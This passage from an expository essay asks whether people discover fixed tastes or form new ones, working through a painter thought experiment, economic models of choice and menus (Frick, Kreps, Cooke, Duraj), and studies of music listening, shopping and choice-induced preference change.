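The unbiased coin passes all of these tests because they compare groups or follow each person along a single path. If vivid and muted courses lead to different average tastes, the course must have affected at least some of the novices, but the averages don't show which ones. If the averages are the same, it may be that nobody's taste depended on her path, or that everybody's did and the effects cancelled out. To find out about one painter, the experimenter would have to rerun her six weeks from the first morning, which is impossible with a person.

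An experimenter can separate the two accounts in a software agent by copying it before its first session. Suppose the agent gives even odds that vivid work suits it, and a hundred copies each take the vivid course from the main test. If vivid work already suits the agent, about 90 copies will end at 0.9. If it doesn't, about ten will. If chance settles the taste during the course, about 50 will. With a hundred different novices, about 50 would end at 0.9 on either account, because the people whom vivid work suits and those whom it doesn't would average out, whereas copies share whatever taste the original had. The experimenter has to give each copy its own random numbers, since copies with the same sessions and random numbers would all end up the same on any model.

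She can also give some copies a course in making vivid work and others a course in making muted work. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of the two styles suits it, and that both courses are equally informative about which one. If the agent already had a taste for one style, about nine in ten copies will settle on the same style, whichever course they take. If exposure creates the taste, copies will tend to prefer the style they worked in. The courses have to be equally informative because copies that learned different amounts could otherwise reach different beliefs about the same fixed taste.

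Even then, two copies may disagree because each has learned a different part of a settled fact. If one copy of the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example hears "banker" from the mother and the other hears "doctor" from the father, the peculiar settled goals in the theorem can still explain the disagreement. The experimenter can then let each copy hear the other parent too. If the copies began with the same beliefs and are learning about a settled goal, they must now agree, because they have the same total evidence. Two copies of the child would still disagree, because the child fixes its goal as soon as either parent answers.

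Experiments with copies can also help show whether one goal governs the whole process. A copy that has finished the course could give one that hasn't started the same news that the friend gave the discovering and drifting painters. Of those two kinds of agent, only the discovering one has reason to act on the news, by skipping most of its experiments. In the fixed-aim formation model, the news helps the agent decide which taste to acquire. In the goal-formation model, the new copy lacks the finished copy's goal, so it has no standing reason to follow the finished copy's advice.

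Researchers have already applied some of this mathematics to software. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested whether several language models' predictions satisfied the martingale condition, using sequences such as biased coin flips. With coin flips, the models mostly passed on short continuations but deviated significantly on longer ones. All but one deviated clearly when the sequences were numbers drawn from a bell curve. These failures didn't involve tastes, so a software agent could also fail a test of its mean or its movement simply because it updates badly.

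### Other reasons for a change

The novices' initial beliefs may be wrong. Suppose all 100 say 0.5, but vivid work already suits 81 of them. The course will go well for about 75, who end at 0.9, while the other 25 end at 0.1. Their mean rises to 0.7 without any change in taste, just as it would if exposure made them like vivid work more. The spread of their answers is one clue, since exposure put everyone at 0.7 in the main test instead of splitting them between 0.9 and 0.1. Recording how much they enjoy each session is a better check. Average enjoyment will rise during the course if exposure increases liking, but will stay level if their tastes are fixed and only their expectations rise.

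In *Heterogeneity, Uncertainty and Learning*, the economists Bunting, Diegert and Maurel (2024) prove that a short record of people's choices and their results, such as jobs and wages, can distinguish traits people already knew about, traits they learned about later, and passing luck. The proof assumes that unknown traits affect people's choices only through what their past results have shown them. It also assumes that the unknown traits and the luck follow bell curves, unless people have no lasting traits that they knew from the start. Because the method assumes these traits are permanent, it measures learning in people with fixed tastes and doesn't test whether their tastes are fixed.

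Growing skill can raise enjoyment as well. A novice may like her tenth vivid session better than her first because she has learned to stop the colours turning muddy. Before and after the course, the experimenter can ask her to rate vivid and muted pictures that other people have made with equal skill. If she enjoys her own pictures more but not other people's, skill is the likely reason. If she also enjoys other people's vivid pictures more, she may have built up a capacity to enjoy them, which Stigler and Becker would not count as a change of taste.

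Boredom works in the opposite direction. If exposure raises the mean by 0.2 and boredom with strong colour lowers it by 0.2, the mean stays at 0.5 and the result looks like discovery. Asking again after two weeks' rest should help, because boredom tends to wear off, but a temporary habit would wear off too. A second group that does the same number of muted sessions can show how much of any change comes from painting itself.

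Noisy reports mainly affect the movement test. If a novice reports her belief with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1, the errors add 2 × 0.1², or 0.02, to her average movement at each step, according to Augenblick and Rabin's formula. Over ten steps they add 0.2, nearly as much as the total movement of 0.25 expected from a learner who starts at 0.5 and ends certain. The errors average out across a large group, so they affect the main test much less.

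People may also break Bayes' rule when they learn. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found that beliefs moved 20 per cent more than uncertainty fell, even though the forecasts weren't about anyone's tastes. The experimenter should therefore give her novices a similar task about a settled fact, such as whether a pigment will fade, and see whether they do worse when the subject is their own taste.

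| Test | Discovery model | Formation models | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean belief after an assigned course | Stays at 0.5 | Shifts if exposure pushes tastes one way, but stays at 0.5 if an unbiased coin settles them | Accurate initial beliefs, independent tastes, no effect of skill or boredom |
| Average enjoyment, first session to last | Stays level | Rises or falls if exposure pushes tastes one way | No effect of skill or boredom |
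| Movement against reduction in uncertainty | Equal on average | Too much movement if liking follows recent sessions, too little if it grows steadily | Bayesian updating, accurate reports, a yes-or-no question, a step that starts away from 0.5 |
| Same sessions in a different order | Same spread of final beliefs | Differs if habits fade, but not for the Pólya urn or the linear rule | Good memory, no contrast between one session and the next |
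| Copies with different courses | Most copies agree, and all do once they share all their evidence | Copies can end with different tastes and keep them | Exact copies, separate random numbers, equally informative courses |
| Advice from a finished copy | New copy uses it to skip experiments | Fixed-aim: new copy uses it to decide which taste to acquire. Goal-formation: no standing reason to follow it | Honest advice that the new copy understands and believes |

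## What do choices between options and menus reveal?

Most of those experiments rely on the painter's reports of what she expects to like. Economists prefer to work from her choices, including choices about which options she will have later.

A single round of choices can't show whether people are learning about fixed tastes or their tastes are changing. Suppose 70 of 100 painters choose vivid work this month and 30 choose muted. They may all have fixed tastes and choose by their current estimates of them, or their tastes may change every month and they choose by this month's. Frick and colleagues show that both accounts can fit data from a single period, but that repeated choices can distinguish them.

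In the general model, a person has a utility function uₜ in each period t. It can change in any way, but she looks ahead and correctly forecasts the possible changes. A learner is a special case. She has one fixed utility function ũ, which she doesn't know, and uₜ is her expectation of ũ given what she knows at t. The researcher sees what share of a large population picks each option, and what people who made the same choice pick next.

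### Choosing the same thing again

A learner has to satisfy a condition that Frick and colleagues call consumption inertia. If she chose A from a menu that also contained B, and later has to choose between A and B alone, there must be some chance that she chooses A again. Write ρ₀(A; M) for the share of people who choose A from the menu M, and ρ₁(A; {A, B} | M, A) for the share of those same people who later choose A over B. Then, leaving ties aside, for any A and B in M,

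if ρ₀(A; M) > 0, then ρ₁(A; {A, B} | M, A) > 0.

This follows from the martingale condition. Someone who chose A expected to like it better than B, so her estimate of the difference, u₀(A) − u₀(B), was positive. Her next estimate will on average equal this one, so it must sometimes be positive too, which means she must sometimes still favour A.

The later menu has to contain only A and B. Suppose a painter thinks it equally likely that vivid work is worth 10 to her and grey work 0, or the reverse. Muted work is worth 6 either way. She chooses muted work now because the other two each have an expected value of 5. Once she knows her taste, she will never choose muted work from all three, but there is a 50% chance that she will choose it when the only alternative is vivid work.

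Inertia is a very weak requirement. If 1,000 painters choose vivid work over muted work, they violate it only if all of them choose muted work next time. They still satisfy it if 999 switch.

The inertia condition is stricter when the options include gambles. Suppose every painter would now give up an afternoon of vivid painting for any chance above 50 per cent of a weekend in Venice, but a month later they all require a chance above 70 per cent. If they are offered a choice between the afternoon and a 60 per cent chance of Venice each time, they all take the gamble the first time and all refuse it the second. This violates inertia, even if they preferred vivid work to muted throughout. Something other than learning has made vivid painting more valuable to them relative to Venice.

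If half the painters held out for 90 per cent in the second month and half for 30, they would satisfy the condition, even though the average would have risen from 50 to 60. A learner could produce this pattern if she might discover that Venice matters more to her than she thought. Suppose she will find either that Venice is worth 1 and the afternoon 0.9, or that Venice is worth 2 and the afternoon 0.6. If both findings are equally likely, Venice is worth 1.5 on average and the afternoon 0.75, so she starts by holding out for 50 per cent. In examples like this, inertia requires only that today's figure fall between her possible figures tomorrow.

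Frick and colleagues prove that inertia, applied to all gambles, is the only further condition that learning imposes on choices of this simple kind, provided that everyone always ranks some pair of options the same way. But the fixed utility in the theorem, ũ, needn't have existed at the start. If a painter's tastes obey the martingale condition, we can let ũ be her utility in the last period, and each earlier uₜ is then her average forecast of it. So her choices can satisfy inertia even if a fair coin flip decides her taste along the way.

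Painters who chose vivid work last month may be more likely to choose it this month than painters who chose muted work. Frick and colleagues call this consumption persistence. They find that neither learning nor consumption persistence implies the other.

Another of their conditions applies both to learners and to people with evolving tastes. Suppose adding grey paints to the first menu attracts some painters who would otherwise have chosen muted work, but none who would have chosen vivid work. The same painters then choose vivid work with or without the grey paints, so their later choices should also be the same. If they aren't, the mere availability of grey paints has affected these painters, which is inconsistent with both accounts.

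### Fixing later choices in advance

Suppose the painter has to decide now what she will make this month and next. She can choose vivid work in both months, muted work in both, or vivid followed by muted. Under Frick and colleagues' stationarity axiom, a learner never chooses the mixed plan when both steady plans are available. She expects to like each style as much next month as this month, so the style she now expects to like better is the better choice for both months. Someone who expects her taste to change may choose the mixed plan. If vivid work is worth 8 to her now and muted work 6, but she expects vivid to be worth 5 and muted 7 next month, the mixed plan is worth 15 and each steady plan 13.

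One such choice is enough to violate the axiom, so this is a sharper test than inertia. But it detects only changes that she foresees and that push her average in one direction. The test also relies on the model's assumption that her enjoyment of next month's pictures doesn't depend on this month's, since a learner who likes variety would choose the mixed plan too.

The main model leaves out any effect of the painter's choices on what she likes or knows. Frick and colleagues describe an extension that includes this effect, in which the researcher records both what each person chose and what she received. Suppose a group of painters all choose a lottery that gives half of them vivid paints and half muted. This choice reveals the same thing about each of them, so if the two halves later choose differently, the paints must have caused the difference. But as with any assigned experience, the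 difference alone doesn't show whether the paints taught the painters something or changed what they like.

People often learn about the world and about themselves at the same time. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, gives the example of an undergraduate who doesn't know which career she would like or which jobs she will be able to get. The researcher sees events, such as her grades, as well as her choices. Duraj compares the case where her taste changes with the case where she gradually learns a fixed taste, and again finds that only choices over several periods can distinguish them. Suppose she would rather spend this year in finance than in government, with every other year held fixed. If she is learning a fixed taste, she must also now prefer finance to government for next year.

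Duraj also measures how fast people learn their tastes. Once the student knows her taste, news can still change her mind about risky options, but not about options whose results don't depend on outside events. A researcher who knows her history can then predict her choices among the latter options, except when there are ties. She is certain of her taste from the first date when this is true for every history she could have had. Duraj counts one student as a faster learner than another if she becomes certain no later than the other does.

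This measure ignores partial progress. A painter who is 99 per cent sure after a week but not certain until the sixth week counts as learning no faster than one who has no idea until then. The measure also assumes that the painter already had a taste to learn.

### Keeping options open

Suppose a gallery offers the painter a year's commission for muted pictures. The contract comes in two versions with the same fee, but one lets her switch to vivid work after the first month. Choosing between the contracts means choosing between menus of styles she can paint later.

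If she is a learner, she may think that muted work is worth 6 to her and vivid work either 9 or 1, with even odds. If she will find out which by the end of the month, the clause raises her average for the rest of the year from 6 to (9 + 6)/2, or 7.5. She would accept a lower fee to keep it. Even if she were sure that vivid work didn't suit her, she would never accept a lower fee to remove the clause, because she could leave it unused. Economists call this a preference for flexibility.

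Now suppose she knows that muted work is worth 6 to her and vivid work 3, but thinks there is an even chance that a month among colourful painters will change her taste and lead her to switch. By her present taste, the contract with the clause is worth (6 + 3)/2, or 4.5, and the contract without it is worth 6. She would accept a lower fee to have the clause removed, because she wants to prevent her later self from switching.

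The painter has reason to bind herself by removing the clause only because she judges the year by her present taste. In the fixed-aim formation model, she wants to make what she will like by then, so she values the clause for the same reason a learner does. She would also keep it in Frick and colleagues' general forward-looking model, where nobody chooses the smaller menu, however tastes evolve. A painter who does not foresee that her taste will change has no reason to remove the clause either. Keeping the clause is therefore hardly evidence for the discovery model, but paying to remove it is evidence against that model.

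That evidence isn't conclusive, since a painter with a fixed taste might expect a moment of weakness, or expect to read too much into one good afternoon. Duraj mentions work by the economist Larry Epstein on people who foresee that they will be tempted to misread evidence. Such people can prefer smaller menus.

She might also choose carelessly. Many statistical models of choice add a random shock to the value of every action, including the act of picking a menu. Frick and colleagues prove that in one widely used version, people pick the smaller menu with a probability between zero and a half. They also describe a student with offers from two PhD programmes who will visit both and can decide before or after the visits. She loses nothing by waiting and may learn something, but in this version she decides early more than half the time. This is because choosing between programmes gives her the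 better of two random shocks, and she would rather have that benefit sooner. A researcher who fits such a model can therefore infer little from one signature on the contract without the clause.

Later choices can show whether the painters foresaw how their preferences would change. In the forward-looking model, painters value the clause in advance exactly when some of them will use it. If a group of painters would pay nothing for the clause, and some of them invoke it after a month, their preferences have changed in a way they didn't foresee. A Bayesian learner can be surprised by what she finds, but she can't have ruled it out beforehand. This pattern would therefore favour the goal-formation model, unless the painters had never considered whether vivid work might suit them.

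### From menus to possible tastes

The economist David Kreps (1979) showed how to use a person's choices between menus to infer which tastes she thinks she may have. If she prefers a menu to every smaller menu made from it, we can treat her as unsure how she will rank the options and as expecting to find out before she chooses one. But Kreps's method doesn't produce a unique list of possible tastes, as Cooke (2017) explains in *Preference discovery and experimentation*.

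The economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) give an example, which Piermont, Takeoka and Teper (2016), in *Learning the Krepsian State*, take up. Applied to the painter, it concerns someone who ranks menus of vivid, muted and grey work only by how many kinds they contain. Either of these lists of equally likely rankings fits her choices:

- **List A:** vivid > muted > grey; muted > grey > vivid; grey > vivid > muted
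- **List B:** vivid > grey > muted; muted > vivid > grey; grey > muted > vivid

The two lists have no ranking in common, but they give menus of the same size the same average value. If her favourite kind of work is worth 3, her next choice 2 and her last 1, then on either list a menu with one kind of work is worth 2 on average, a menu with two kinds is worth 8/3, and a menu with all three is worth 3.

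Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this problem by letting menus contain lotteries, which makes the set of possible rankings unique. Under further assumptions, including that she never prefers a smaller menu, the value of a menu A is

V(A) = Σ μ(u) max u(a),

where the sum runs over her possible tastes u, μ(u) is the probability of each, and the maximum is over the options a in A. However, the formula depends only on the product of probability and utility, so it can't separate how likely a taste is from how intense it is.

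Suppose Anna thinks she is equally likely to like only vivid work or only muted work, and whichever she likes will be worth 4 to her. Beth thinks there is a 1/5 chance that she will like only vivid work, which would then be worth 10, and a 4/5 chance that she will like only muted work, which would then be worth 2.5. Multiplying each chance by its value gives 2 in every case (1/2 × 4, 1/5 × 10 and 4/5 × 2.5). For both women, a menu is therefore worth twice the highest chance of vivid work that any option in it offers, plus twice the highest chance of muted work. Vivid work alone is worth 2, muted work alone is worth 2, and a choice between them is worth 4. Anna and Beth value every menu of this kind equally, so we can't tell from their menu choices that Anna is much more uncertain about herself than Beth.

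Their later choices can reveal the intensities. Half the painters like Anna will later choose vivid work, but only a fifth of those like Beth will. Dividing 2 by these frequencies gives intensities of 4 and 10. Frick and colleagues build on work by Ahn and Sarver (2013) that combines menu choices with later choices in this way. The method requires many similar painters who forecast their own choices correctly.

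The other solution is to assume that some things are worth the same to her whatever her taste. Cooke assigns the best option a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0 under every taste. Suppose a weekend in Venice is worth 10 to both Anna and Beth under either taste, so a 50 per cent chance of it is worth 5. Adding vivid work to a menu containing only this gamble gains Anna nothing, since vivid work is worth at most 4 to her. It gains Beth 1/5 × (10 − 5), or 1. But we can't test this assumption from menu choices. Beth would make the same choices if she thought the two tastes equally likely, valued her favourite work at 4 under either, and valued Venice at 4 if she liked vivid work and 16 if she liked muted.

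Piermont and colleagues use plans that cover several periods, rather than lotteries, to identify the possible rankings. Suppose each plan assigns the painter vivid or muted work in the first month, vivid or grey in the second, muted or grey in the third, and vivid work from then on. Her favourite plan then reveals her whole ranking. If it starts with vivid, vivid, grey, she ranks vivid work first, then grey, then muted. That ranking is only on list B. Suppose a menu already contains the best plan for every ranking on list A. Adding this plan then benefits a painter with the tastes on list B, but not one with the tastes on list A.

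The method assumes, as the discovery model does, that whichever ranking she turns out to have will stay the same from month to month. It can therefore show which fixed tastes she thinks possible, but not whether her taste is fixed.

### When she learns by trying things

In the work of Kreps and of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, a person learns her taste regardless of what she does. Cooke instead studies choices between pairs, each consisting of something to consume now and a menu to choose from later. His example is Alice, who knows how much she likes the bus but has never used Uber. She may see no value in keeping Uber as an option tomorrow if she takes the bus today, but if she takes Uber today, she wants the option in case she likes it. She may also want it after a ride with Lyft, a rival service, because how much she likes one is evidence of how much she would like the other.

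The painter in the ten-session example is in the same position when she has two sessions left. Muted work is worth 0.6 to her, and vivid work is worth 1 or 0 with even odds. If she starts with a muted picture, having vivid paints available in the second session adds nothing, because she would still expect only 0.5 from them. If she starts with a vivid one, having a choice between muted and vivid in the second session is worth 0.8, compared with 0.6 for muted alone and 0.5 for vivid alone.

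In Cooke's model, what a person consumes today affects how much they value having a choice tomorrow, but not how much they value any single fixed option. The painter should therefore value a fixed vivid session tomorrow at 0.5, whichever kind she paints today. This is another form of the martingale condition, and a researcher can test it before the painter has painted anything. Suppose instead that she expects one vivid session to make the next worth 0.8 for certain. She will then pay more for a fixed vivid session tomorrow if she paints a vivid picture today, and she won't pay anything to have muted work as an alternative. A predictable change of taste gives her a reason to want a particular option, rather than a choice, as learning would. However, if chance settles her taste in the first session with even odds, she will value every pair as a learner does.

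Alice can reveal uncertainty about her tastes without choosing a menu. Suppose she takes the bus today if she will walk to work from tomorrow, but takes Uber today if she will choose between bus and Uber several more times. Cooke defines experimentation by this kind of reversal and shows that it partly identifies the tastes she thinks possible. But the painter who had to practise with strong colour knew her tastes all along, and she also reversed her choice, preferring vivid work only if she had at least seven sessions. So we can safely infer uncertainty from a reversal only if today's activity doesn't change the value of a fixed option tomorrow.

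Choices among all such pairs identify both the possible tastes and what Alice expects to learn from each experience. Cooke shows that a small set of menus resembling financial options is enough. Suppose, for example, that the painter will try vivid work and then choose between more of it and a fallback of known worth. If making the fallback worth 0.01 more makes the menu worth 0.004 more, she must think there is a 40 per cent chance that she will use the fallback. This inference again requires the fallback to be worth the same under every taste.

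Piermont and colleagues make a weaker assumption than Cooke about what a person learns from experience. Cooke assumes that she learns exactly how much she likes something when she tries it, while they assume that she learns only how she ranks the things she has tried. Their method therefore identifies her rankings but not how strong her preferences are. Because their model covers many periods, it can also identify what she expects to learn along each path of consumption, and how each thing she might learn would change her preferences. Cooke's model can't trace this sequence of learning because it has only one round of consumption before the final choice.

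In one example, someone is unsure which laptop and which phone she prefers. If she finds she prefers the PC, she will certainly prefer the Android phone. If she finds she prefers the Mac, she might prefer either phone, but on balance expects to prefer the iPhone. After trying only the laptops, she should be just as happy to choose between two bundles, the PC with the Android phone or the Mac with the iPhone, as to choose a laptop and a phone separately. If she would pay extra to choose separately, she expects her phone preference to depend on something she can't learn from the laptops, which could be information from elsewhere or a change in her taste.

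## What has been found about everyday tastes?

Most researchers who study everyday tastes record what people listen to, order or buy, and sometimes ask how much they like it. These data are simpler than data from menus or assigned courses of experience. Some researchers conclude that people are learning their tastes, and others that people come to like what they have chosen.

### Learning by trying

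In *Learning by consuming in the lab*, Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026) had 140 people in Paris, mostly university students, choose music 50 times in a row. Each time, they picked one of four styles, heard a random one-minute sample and rated it out of ten. For 68 people the styles were familiar: pop and rock, classical, rap and R&B, and jazz and blues. The other 72 chose between traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia, which probably few of them had heard before. Everyone took home a recording of ten of their tracks, a set the experimenters chose from five random ones using that person's ratings. This gave people a reason to rate honestly.

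People who are discovering their tastes should explore more among styles they don't know, and less as the session goes on, and these listeners did both. Lévy-Garboua and colleagues measured how far each person concentrated on a few styles by squaring the share of her choices that went to each style and adding up the squares. This gives 1 for someone who always picks the same style and 0.25 for someone who divides her choices equally. The average over the first 12 rounds was 0.42 with familiar music and 0.29 with unfamiliar music. It rose to 0.54 and 0.37 over the next 13 rounds and barely changed after that.

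A taste that grew stronger with each hearing could produce the same rise, so the ratings matter more than the choices. In the model that Lévy-Garboua and colleagues fitted, the rating of a sample is

u = v + α/(1 + n),

where v is the listener's liking for the track itself and n is the number of times she has now heard the style. Her liking for the tracks of one style varies around an average that never changes, and she learns this average by Bayesian updating. If α is positive, the style loses some of its appeal with repetition, whereas a negative α would mean that it grew on her. The estimates were clearly positive for four styles (pop and rock, rap and R&B, African and European) and indistinguishable from zero for the rest, so no style detectably grew on its listeners. Average ratings of unfamiliar music fell from 5.07 in the first 12 rounds to 4.72 in the last 25.

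This is evidence against a quick effect of exposure on liking. Slower effects are still possible, because each person heard only 50 minutes of music, and boredom may have hidden a growing taste. People also chose what to hear, so those who avoided Asian music, the least popular of the unfamiliar styles, had little chance to get used to it.

Lévy-Garboua and colleagues also report that people's predictions moved closer to their lasting tastes. For African music, the average gap between the two shrank from 2.28 points to 0.43. But the model, not the listener, makes these predictions, starting from how often each person said she already listened to a style and then averaging in her ratings. It estimates her lasting taste from the same ratings, so the prediction and the estimate would tend to converge even if the session had created the taste.

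The choices don't show that people explored on purpose, either. The best-fitting model adds randomness to each choice, in amounts that shrink over the session, and it can't distinguish a choice made to learn something from one made on a whim. By its estimates, people passed over the style with the highest predicted enjoyment 61.5 per cent of the time with unfamiliar music and 44.7 per cent with familiar music. With unfamiliar music, where there was most to learn, people who explored a lot early on gave the same average rating, 4.87, as people who explored little. With familiar music, the early explorers gave higher ratings, 5.68 compared with 5.43, apparently because variety kept them from getting bored.

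Delaney and colleagues have better evidence that people look ahead. In their online experiment, 646 people in the United States spent a small budget on bread and 10 invented fruits in each of 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit was worth a fixed number of points per unit, and the experimenters later converted the points into money. People started with a rough guess of each fruit's value and learned its true value by buying one unit. The proportion of fruits that people had tried by a given round depended on how many rounds they had been promised. Myopic learners would ignore the number of rounds left, so at least some people were buying fruit to learn.

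Many people didn't buy enough fruit to discover all their tastes. Only 16 per cent of those with ten rounds tried every fruit, compared with 50 per cent of those with 20. In both groups, about a third of people tried every fruit that had looked better than bread at the outset, but not every fruit that really was better. These people had little reason to keep looking. As the theory predicts, people's guesses also became too low. The errors averaged roughly zero at the start, but on goods with true values from 50 to 80, people with ten rounds ended up guessing 2.9 points too low on average, and those with 20 guessed 2.0 points too low.

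The experimenters fixed everyone's tastes, so the experiment can't show that tastes outside the laboratory are fixed. It does show how erratically people choose when their tastes are fixed. In the last round, participants had nothing to gain from learning more, and the screen displayed their current estimate of every value. Yet only 65 per cent of people with ten rounds and 69 per cent of those with 20 chose the purchases that looked best by those estimates. A shopper who keeps changing her mind may therefore have stable tastes but choose carelessly.

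Real purchases also show signs of deliberate exploration. In *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019) studied orders from an online food delivery service and found that customers actively tried to reduce their uncertainty about restaurants. *Exploration in the wild*, an earlier version of the paper, lists 1,613,967 orders from 195,333 customers, or about eight each. It also reports that customers explored more or less depending on the average quality of restaurants in their city, and that they used the features of restaurants to guess which unfamiliar ones would be good.

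Seeking out uncertain options is evidence of a standing goal. A customer who merely repeats whatever went well last time has no reason to favour a restaurant because she knows little about it, although a customer who likes novelty might. The result is much weaker evidence that her tastes existed beforehand. She may be uncertain about a new noodle bar's cooking rather than her own tastes, and a customer whose tastes were still forming would also have reason to find out which restaurants cook well. The period was probably also too short to show much change in tastes as they formed. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior* describes a dataset from the delivery company Deliveroo with the same number of customers, which covers only February and March 2018.

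A delivery company also influences what its customers can learn about their tastes, since it decides how to present the restaurants. Della Lena and colleagues note that firms and digital platforms often design the sequence of experiences through which people discover their preferences. If an app keeps showing someone burger bars, a run of burgers in her record partly results from what the app showed her, so it would be risky to read it as the discovery of an existing taste or the formation of a new one.

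### Staying with a brand

Supermarket records seem to support the opposite view, that tastes follow choices. Peter Riefer, Bradley Love and colleagues analysed the purchases of more than 280,000 shoppers over several years in six categories: beer, bread, coffee, toilet paper, washing detergent and yogurt. As *New model predicts when people are willing to try new things* (2017) explains, the more times in a row people had bought a product, the more likely they were to buy it again, until they tried something new and the cycle restarted. The researchers then sent thousands of shoppers coupons for new products, and people who had recently switched brands were twice as likely to use them.

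Earlier experiments with money had found the reverse, that the longer people had taken a reward of known size, the more likely they were to try an uncertain one next. Love infers that when rewards are subjective, choices drive preferences, so that someone who buys a BMW becomes a BMW person.

The supermarket data differ from the results of the money experiments, but this difference doesn't count against the discovery model. In many experiments of that kind, the value of each option changes over time, so a person becomes less certain about an option she has neglected and has more reason to check it. Detergents probably change much less. If a shopper has a fixed taste and the brands don't change, each satisfactory wash makes her surer of her favourite and leaves her less to gain from trying another. She too would explore less as her run of purchases grew longer. The data do count against the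 hypothesis that shoppers expect brands to keep changing.

Heckman's spurious state dependence could also produce the pattern. If half the shoppers switch brands on 40 per cent of their trips and the other half on 10 per cent, regardless of what they bought before, people who have just switched have a 34 per cent chance of switching next time, compared with about 13 per cent for people who have stayed with one brand on their last five trips. The recent switchers would be more than twice as likely to switch again, even though no purchase had affected anyone.

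Riefer and colleagues found that people who often tried new beers also tended to try new detergents, and that each person's overall rate of exploration stayed stable over the years. Because shoppers differ in this way, researchers who want to show that repetition itself reduces exploration need a separate baseline for each shopper, as Heckman recommends.

The economists Jean-Pierre Dubé, Günter Hitsch and Peter Rossi addressed both problems in *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (2010). They studied American households' purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Households were more likely to buy the brand they had bought last time, even after the economists allowed for a very flexible range of lasting differences between households. They then tested whether this inertia came from loyalty (buying a brand raises the household's later preference for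 it), the cost of searching for alternatives, or learning about the brands. Inertia caused by learning should weaken as a household gets to know the brands, because it learns less from each purchase. The data fitted loyalty, but not search or learning.

This is the strongest of the shopping studies against a pure discovery model. In the loyalty model, a household's preference depends on which brand it bought most recently, so the order of purchases matters, and no fixed propensity can reproduce the pattern. This inertia goes well beyond the condition that Frick and colleagues derive for learners, which requires only some chance of repeating a choice. But "loyalty" here means that the last brand bought has an advantage in later choices, and the household needn't enjoy that juice more. It may just find reconsidering a nuisance. The researchers could have separated a change in taste from a reluctance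 to reconsider by asking people to rate unlabelled juices before and after a month with one brand.

Most households have also bought margarine for years, so there may be little left to learn about it. Lin and colleagues chose nappies because they expected new parents to be learning from experience. Their finding that shoppers look ahead is compatible with the finding that margarine buyers are loyal, because a person may learn which brands suit her in the first few months and then stay with one out of habit.

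### Answers that depend on the question

Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec doubt that people always know whether they would enjoy an experience. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2006), they asked some students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, and others whether they would listen if he paid them. The first group then treated the reading as worth paying for, and the second as something they should be paid to hear. In both groups the sums rose with the length of the reading, so either group's answers alone would have looked like the result of a settled taste.

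The result is hard to explain if people know their tastes, but the discovery model doesn't assume that they do. Suppose a student thinks the reading is equally likely to be worth three dollars or minus three dollars to her, so its expected value is zero. If she believes that people ask "would you pay?" three times as often about pleasant events as about unpleasant ones, the question raises her probability of enjoying the reading to 0.75, and its expected value to $1.50. If the other question is equally strong evidence that the reading is unpleasant, it lowers the expected value to minus $1.50. Her estimate changes because she treats the question as a hint about the poetry, while her taste stays the same. This explanation wouldn't apply to a student who knew that the experimenters had assigned the questions at random.

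Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, accept that the situation can shape preferences but think that researchers have exaggerated how much it does. They distinguish constructed preferences, which the situation produces, from inherent ones, which a person brings with her. A child who has never eaten chocolate may already have a disposition towards sweet food, and will then prefer chocolate to broccoli the first time she tries both. They describe a model by Amos Tversky and Itamar Simonson that combines the two:

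V(x, S) = v(x) + θg(x, S).

Here v(x) is the value an option x has in every setting, g(x, S) is the effect of the particular set of options S, and θ is the weight of that effect. If we loosely treat the question as the setting in the poetry reading example, v(x) would be what the student thinks of the reading regardless of which of the two questions is asked.

A researcher can estimate how much the setting matters by varying it. But the remaining part, v(x), isn't necessarily a taste that was there from the start. Kivetz and colleagues say that dispositions may be innate, date from early childhood or develop later, and that constructed preferences may affect how these dispositions evolve. They also concede that it is currently hard to test whether inherent or constructed preferences drove any particular choice.

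### Rating, choosing and rating again

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment that seems to show people's tastes changing to fit their choices. People rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this change "spreading". A common explanation is that rejecting something attractive is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by deciding that they like what they chose.

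The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that error in the ratings can produce spreading even if nobody's liking changes. Suppose a woman rates two posters 5 each, but her true liking for each is equally likely to be 4 or 6. Of the four equally likely cases, she likes both posters at 4 in one, both at 6 in another, and one at 4 and the other at 6 in the remaining two. If she chooses the poster she likes more, and picks at random when she likes them equally, the results are as follows.

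| True liking for the two posters | Chosen poster | Rejected poster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 and 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average | 5.5 | 4.5 |

If the errors in her second ratings average zero, her rating of the chosen poster will rise from 5 to 5.5 on average, and her rating of the rejected one will fall to 4.5. Her choice only revealed a difference that the first ratings missed, though the one-point gap looks like an effect of choosing. Heckman's distinction applies here too. Her choice predicts her later rating because both reflect the same lasting preference.

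Chen and Risen added a control group whose members rated the items twice and only then chose, so the choice couldn't have affected either rating. In the example, the posters she later chooses still average 5.5 in the second rating and those she rejects average 4.5, so the control group shows the full spread of one point. Chen and Risen also found spreading in their own control group. A real effect of choice has to appear as additional spreading among people who choose between the two ratings, and earlier experiments had usually lacked this comparison.

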